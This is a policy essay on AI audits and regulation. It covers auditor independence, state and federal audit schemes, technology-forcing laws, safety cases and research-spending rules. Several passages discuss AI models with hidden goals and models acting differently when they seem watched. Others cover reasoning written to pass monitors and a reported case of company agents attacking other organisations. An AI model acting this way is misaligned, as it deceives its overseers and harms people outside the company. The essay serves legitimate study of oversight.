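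Supporters of AI audits often answer that auditors need to protect their reputations. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it approved the books of the energy company Enron, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites this as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. Scholl accepts the example but argues that governments have since chosen to keep the big accounting firms in business because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. By the arithmetic above, a fine that small would not deter leniency even if the auditor were certain to be caught.

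Pollution inspectors in Gujarat and credit rating agencies had one advantage over AI auditors. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions twice, and, as a commenter under Scholl's article pointed out, a rating agency could at least read every loan in the bundle.

### AI audits as of December 2026

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 makes it illegal from January 2029 to sell a covered AI audit without registering with the state. A registered auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary government credential for "independent verification organisations", its term for auditors that show expertise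 in AI risk.

Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. SB 813 gives companies a reason to buy one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. After analysing the gaps, an auditor can also reuse work that a company has already paid for under similar schemes. Mondaq's examples of such schemes include SOC 2, the kind of report at the centre of the Delve accusations.

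Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines up by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027 and open the register by the end of that year. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on tougher measures, including auditors placed inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

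Illinois is the only one of these states that requires the audit. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September. According to the National Law Review, the accord says each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of findings. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, no testing methods and no requirement to publish results.

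In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to agree on dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they are due to set standards for the controls that the auditors are meant to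 check.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Who picks, who pays and who rechecks

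Gujarat's experience suggests asking three things about any of these schemes.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The board, on paper |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Independent engineers, on 20% of visits |
| California | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The state, when it investigates an alleged violation |
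| Illinois | The company | The company | Outsiders, from a redacted copy |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company's own board committee |

All three AI schemes look like the old Gujarat system. California has the strictest rules on who may audit, but Gujarat also had rules on qualifications and certificates, and its auditors still reported a legal reading for most of the plants that broke the particle limit. SB 813 may even make lenient audits more valuable to companies, because a favourable audit can help them in court. Illinois has the advantage of publishing audits, so a researcher may notice that one skipped something, but she cannot tell from a redacted copy whether the auditor measured anything correctly.

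It is still undecided who would license the auditors under the FRONTIER Act and who would pay them. Broadband Breakfast lists both questions among the matters for the next Congress.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that the government license private verifiers of AI safety. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants, and an AI company that chose to get a verifier's certificate would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman hopes to "insulate the facts" about a model from the politics of deciding what to do about them. The scheme would also bring in money for testing, because rival verifiers would have reason to develop better methods. It grew out of a 2023 idea of the scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which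 the private regulator could also punish a company. Scholl objects that the only serious penalty a verifier could impose under Fathom's version is to drop its own customer.

Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price while meeting the government's minimum, because anything else would be "bad business". Many customers of AI companies would not mind, since they bear only part of the harm a model might do. Assigning verifiers at random, which reformers also discussed for the rating agencies, would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

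Auditors in the second year of the Gujarat experiment could not compete for clients, but they still competed on accuracy because the most accurate third earned 50% more than the least accurate. A regulator could pay AI auditors the same way if it could find out whose audits were accurate.

Outside audits keep compliance honest for some tests, because a second team can rerun a weapons question set or repeat an attack on a model's filters. For subtler problems, Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from the economist Rahman, who imagined an employer slipping an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reported it. They thought this impractical for pollution, because someone would have to make a factory pollute more. It is easier with AI, because a regulator could give auditors a deliberately flawed model without anyone releasing it. The flaw could be a hidden aim of the kind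 researchers already plant, and the regulator could pay more to auditors who find it. This would reveal which auditors are careless, though an auditor who finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

Miranda Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Evidence from Gujarat supports her view, since factories there cut pollution when a regulator that could turn off their electricity received honest readings. In Illinois, a company that departs from its own framework risks a fine, so a critical audit there could have consequences. Under the accord, a bad report has no consequences unless the company's directors act on it. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote also warns that the industry may capture its auditors,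 and that audit rules could protect established companies from new competitors.

### Whether auditors have methods and people

Even a fully independent auditor needs to know what a rigorous AI audit involves, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no accepted standard for one. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. They describe the first as the peak of current practice and recommend that the leading companies adopt the second soon. The third and fourth, at which an auditor could eventually rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want conclusions to expire when the model or its surroundings change. A yearly audit like Illinois's would be out of date for much of the year.

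Audits of AI models face a difficulty that factory audits did not, because a model may itself change its behaviour depending on who seems to be using it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models were more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI companies. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that of newer models no longer does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

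Placing evaluators inside a company would give them better access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September letting them see roughly what the company's own risk staff see and publish their findings. The company could remove secret or legally protected material, but not findings that were only unfavourable. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. But he thinks auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a "recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken those friendships, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

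Outside audits would draw on the same few people as safety research. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role. If each of the six companies in the accord needed ten full-time evaluators, that would occupy 60 people who could otherwise study unsolved problems. Rechecking a fifth of the evaluators' work would take about 12 more. Independence rules shrink the supply further. The person best able to audit a model's safeguards may be an engineer who built them and recently left the company, and California would bar her from that audit for a year.

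Some of those 60 would still be doing research, because an auditor who can design her own tests has to find out whether they are valid, which is measurement science. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for the work that would make the two highest levels possible. Checking that the right executive signed a form doesn't require research skills. California already accepts licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, and a company that hired them to audit its framework would take hardly anyone away from research.

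## Rules designed to reward progress on unsolved AI safety problems

An audit of an AI company's safety framework gives the company no reason to work on problems the framework leaves out. Lawmakers who want companies to work on those problems can reward results, such as a measured reduction in a risk. They can also reward a process for finding and managing risks, an argument that a system is safe enough, or research spending.

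Hidden goals are a hard test for all four designs. A model has a hidden goal if it secretly pursues an aim its developer did not intend. Navaie calls this an evidence-of-absence problem, because the developer has to show that something will not happen, even in conditions nobody tested. Ordinary testing soon becomes impractical. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 trials. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million clean trials. These figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in trials as it does elsewhere, which may not be true of a model with a hidden goal.

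### A target that few cars could meet

A technology-forcing law sets a target that existing products cannot meet, with a deadline and a penalty, so that companies have to develop something better. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress told car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. The fine was up to $10,000 a car, more than most cars cost. Congress had some reason to doubt that car makers would act voluntarily, because in 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

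Most manufacturers adopted the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust that uses metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Engineers had known the principle since the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the metals. The EPA therefore required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

The law allowed a one-year delay if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology was not ready. The EPA refused a delay in 1972, but a federal court told it to reconsider, partly because shutting down a major manufacturer would badly hurt the economy. The agency then granted the delay but set interim limits, and most 1975 models sold in the United States had converters. Further delays followed, and in 1977 Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams a mile.

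| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90% cut | Model year in which that limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Every deadline in the law was missed, but within about a decade the law had led manufacturers to equip nearly every new American car with a technology they had resisted. It helped that inspectors could measure exhaust gases and that the basic chemistry was already known.

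Karnofsky, drawing on his experience with Anthropic's old policy, wants safety goals to be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning worth reaching even if some of the reasoning behind them is wrong. The 1970 targets were ambitious, but achievable only with repeated delays. They best meet the third criterion, because cleaner exhaust was worth having whatever the exact harm from each pollutant, and unleaded petrol had its own health benefit.

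A law banning the release of any model with hidden goals would be ambitious, but nobody knows whether companies could comply, and officials cannot measure hidden goals the way they measure car emissions.

A target for detection is more practical. Suppose an outside team trains hidden aims into 20 copies of a company's model, leaves another 20 clean, and asks the company's researchers to say which are which. The law could require them to identify at least 18 of the altered copies while wrongly flagging no more than two of the clean ones. Without the second condition, the researchers could pass by flagging every copy. Officials could raise the target or use new ways of planting aims each year. This target does well on the first two of Karnofsky's criteria but less well on the third, because planted aims may differ from accidental ones.

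### Limits tied to safety progress

Two proposals from late November 2026 would apply a form of technology-forcing to AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for American legislation. According to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the fifth principle would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards. A company that wanted to build a more capable model would have to solve the safety problem first. The threat is stronger than a fine, but the car makers' delays show how hard it is for a government to carry out a threat against a large industry. Karnofsky also felt the pressure that such a threshold puts on the people who judge whether a model has crossed it.

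Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. The wait would give researchers time but wouldn't require the company to use it for safety research. Anthropic's own decisions suggest how the time might help. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others. But Anthropic made these choices voluntarily and is the source for the figures.

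OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as safety methods improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore build a more capable model without its perplexity changing much. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

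For the first limit, OpenAI wants to focus on monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability bears directly on hidden goals, but careless rewards could easily damage it, because a developer could train a model to write reasoning that reads well to a monitor but leaves out what drives its behaviour. To avoid pressuring models in this way, OpenAI's training guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A law that rewarded high monitorability scores would need a similar ban.

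Some critics want more than conditional limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently.

### Requiring companies to plan

In a 2003 paper, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the name "management-based regulation" to rules that require a company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and check that the plan works. A regulator can set a limit on harm if it can measure harm easily, and it can specify equipment if it oversees many similar factories. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit cases where the regulator can do neither. In food safety, a standard example, a company that makes cooked chicken identifies where bacteria could survive, sets a minimum oven temperature, records each batch and decides in advance what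 to do with a batch that doesn't reach that temperature.

Lori Bennear's 2007 study of American factories offers some evidence that this works. Factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the effect faded after several years. One plausible explanation is that the first plan uncovers cheap improvements and later plans repeat it.

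Hidden goals in an AI system can't be checked with a simple measurement, as an oven's temperature can. A planning rule could still require a company to list the unsolved problems on which its safety claims depend and to report each year what it had learned about them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested that critics judge early safety frameworks less by their rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether companies list key open questions and eventually resolve them. Both measures are easy to game, since a company could revise its wording every month or list only easy questions. To help prevent this, outside researchers could nominate some of the questions, and the rule could allow a well-documented failure to count as an acceptable answer.

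Existing process rules do not go as far as rewarding progress on unsolved safety problems. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. As with Anthropic's two documents, the one written for legal compliance may have little influence on the company's hardest work.

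### A safety case before training continues

Safety cases were first proposed for AI mainly to justify using or releasing a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines a safety case by whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make them harder to write for AI than for aircraft.

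The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of finished models. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

A safety case for hidden goals might resemble the four claims that Apollo Research agreed to assess at OpenAI in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

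1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if monitors would have missed it. If the company cannot support the fourth claim, and a regulator or an executive will not let training continue without that support, the company has to fund work on detection.

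People may write the document to get approval, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. OpenAI's guidelines include several defences against this, which Bu Shuqing lists in a Chinese article, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are assessed on its safety in their performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence, and training stops automatically if staff do not respond to a serious alert in time.

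These defences depend on managers who also want the model finished. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, report that two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, and that the executives ignored them to meet release deadlines. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote that the company was not as careful as he thought necessary, according to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*. A dissent report would have given the employees a formal channel but would not have made the executives agree with them.

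In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that a list of risks leaves out the ones nobody thought of. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if safeguards stopped it.

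Several additions would make it harder for a company to comply only on paper. The company could state before the run which findings would stop it, so that managers could not change the criteria afterwards. It could publish the dissent report and the reply, with dangerous details removed. Someone whose pay does not depend on the release could hold one of the vetoes. Outsiders could also ask how many safety cases had led to a changed or stopped run, though a company might respond by staging a few small changes.

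Outside assessors can test the argument only if they have enough access. Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four groups OpenAI has brought in will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they have no access to its internal messages.

### Paying for research, and relabelling

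In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies underfund safety research because each pays the full cost of its own research up front, but rivals can use much of what it learns.

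The proposal rewards work on unsolved problems as well as solved ones, so a company could fund research on hidden goals without knowing how to solve the problem. But the company also decides what to call safety. If it spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $0.3 billion on safety, and the law requires $3 billion for safety, it could relabel other research to make up the difference.

| Existing spending that the company now calls safety | Billion dollars |
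|---|---|
| Original safety research | 0.3 |
| Training the chatbot to give answers customers prefer | 1.5 |
| Protecting the company's computers | 0.6 |
| Filtering illegal content | 0.4 |
| Testing products for errors | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 |

A company required to spend a third of its research budget on safety could comply by relabelling existing work, without spending any more money. Some of that work does improve safety, which makes the relabelling hard to challenge. The company could also reclassify capability research as product engineering, which would shrink its research budget and therefore the amount it must spend on safety.

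Something similar happened in China, where companies got large tax cuts if their research spending passed a set share of sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research that companies reported, though the policy also increased real research. An AI rule could aim for the same benefit with less relabelling by defining a narrow category, such as research on detecting deception, and having outside scientists review a random sample of projects. A narrow category is easier to check but more likely to miss the next important problem.

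Prizes pay only for success, so a company cannot collect one by relabelling its other spending as safety research. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, and judges could test a method by sailing to a port whose position they knew. Judges could test a tool for detecting an AI model's hidden goals only on models in which the organisers had planted such goals. A contestant could then enter a tool that merely recognises traces of the planting method, so the organisers would need to keep some of their methods secret until the final test. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work for years without payment.

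American drug law rewards companies for studying a drug in children, whether or not the drug works in them. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to send a company a written request for such studies, and a company that carries them out as asked gets six more months without generic competition. This removes a reason to hide a disappointing result. It also makes it harder to pass off other work as the rewarded research, because officials describe the study in advance.

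But the size of the reward depends on the drug's total sales. Li and colleagues (2007) estimated that the net return on nine drugs ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Companies therefore had most to gain from studying drugs that sold well to adults, which were not always the ones children most needed.

An AI version might shorten Amodei's waiting period from 90 days to 60 for a company that completed a requested study of hidden goals. Officials would have to choose the question, because companies could otherwise propose studies they had nearly finished and present them as new. The reward would also speed up the release of the most capable models and leave less time to test them.

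Insurance could also pay for research, though less directly, because an insurer that covers several AI companies gains if all of them have fewer accidents. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes funded safety research, but that some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. He favours a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, preferably owned by the companies it covers, and expects lawmakers would have to require it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the article. An insurer would struggle to price the risk from hidden goals because it has no claims history for them.

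### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Even a well-chosen reward can fail if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical assistant. The developer first raises the model's safety to a level *x*. The specialist then raises it to *y*, and they share the revenue, which grows with *y*. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest case, revenue equals *y* and is split evenly, so the developer earns *y*/2 − *x*² and the specialist earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

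Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to safety, and the product reaches 0.50. Suppose the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.40. If the developer does nothing, the specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the work, so it complies. The developer then earns 0.200 at no cost, more than the 0.188 it earned without the rule. It therefore does nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

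| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist, 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist, 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer, 0.50, and specialist, 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

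The 0.49 case and the final row use the paper's numbers, although in the paper the two companies bargain over the split. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires. A strong enough rule raises safety but can leave the specialist with nothing. Slightly higher minimums for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. The companies cannot reach this outcome by agreement, because the specialist would gain by cutting its effort once the developer had invested.

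This may give companies a reason to ask for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national rules. A large company may also want rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to comply with.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that officials can measure safety perfectly and punish every breach, that customers pay more for a safer product, and that both companies know how to make it safer. The last assumption fails for hidden goals, since the maker of a medical assistant cannot remove a goal that nobody can detect in the underlying AI model. Even a strict rule would do little about this problem if it applied only to the specialist.

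The theorem about backfiring does not apply to the American frontier laws, because they regulate developers. The EU regulates both parties, though its high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The theorem fits better where a government regulates only a particular use of AI, such as medical chatbots, but not the underlying model.

### Keeping required tests from freezing

A rule that rewards progress still has to stop rewarding an old method when a better one appears. The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, after which a test no longer counts unless officials renew it. A 12-month limit would have retired SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4 before they failed, but METR's revised tasks reached their ceiling in just over three months, so officials would also need the power to withdraw a test early. The law must also say what happens if a test expires without a replacement. A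 company that could simply stop testing would benefit from the lack of a test. Companies would have a reason to fund a replacement if officials assumed the dangerous ability was present until a new test showed otherwise, as they assume high emissions when data from power station chimneys is missing.

Hidden tests make it harder to train a model on the answers. Suppose a public laboratory draws 200 questions at random from a pool of 2,000 for each model a company submits. If the company can record the questions, it will have seen about 65% of the pool after ten models. The laboratory should therefore limit what the company can record, and it must keep writing new questions, which costs money every year. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the test, so the laboratory could publish old questions as it retires them.

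Companies have little reason to report a flaw that helps them pass a required test. A law could give them credit for reporting it, for example by accepting a company's old result for a few months while officials repair the test. Credit should depend on evidence that others can check, or companies would report trivial faults to postpone difficult tests. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that followed the new rules would remain liable for harm, so it would still have a reason to run a better test than the law required. A European presumption of conformity weakens that reason.

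None of these safeguards provides a test for hidden goals. Public money can pay to develop one before any company needs it. It can also pay for studies that might show an official test to be wrong, as the CAST trial did for heart drugs. Some of the grants should go to people with no stake in the existing test.

### What is law and what is only proposed

At the start of December 2026, the law had gone furthest with process rules.

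| What the rule rewards | Enacted for AI | Only proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| A result | No required level of safety for frontier models | Amodei's power to block models; OpenAI's capability limits |
| A process | EU duties and California's law, in force; New York and Illinois, from 2027 | A waiting period before new models help build their successors |
| An argument | Model reports under the EU's optional Code of Practice | Safety cases before training continues, which OpenAI says it has introduced |
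| Research spending | No duty on companies; a Californian computing cluster, if the legislature funds it | Bengio's one-third share; prizes; a reward like the one for studies in children |
| Updating | Powers to change the EU's computing threshold; yearly reviews of California's definitions | Expiry dates, hidden tests and credit for reporting flaws in required tests |

Congress may take up some of the proposals in January, when Democrats gain control of both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form the Democrats' AI policy would take. States could make a smaller change by adding an eleventh topic to the ten that their laws already require frameworks to cover. Under this topic, a company would list the unsolved problems on which its safety claims depend and report each year on its work on them. To encourage ambitious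 entries, the law would have to penalise false or missing reports but not failed experiments.
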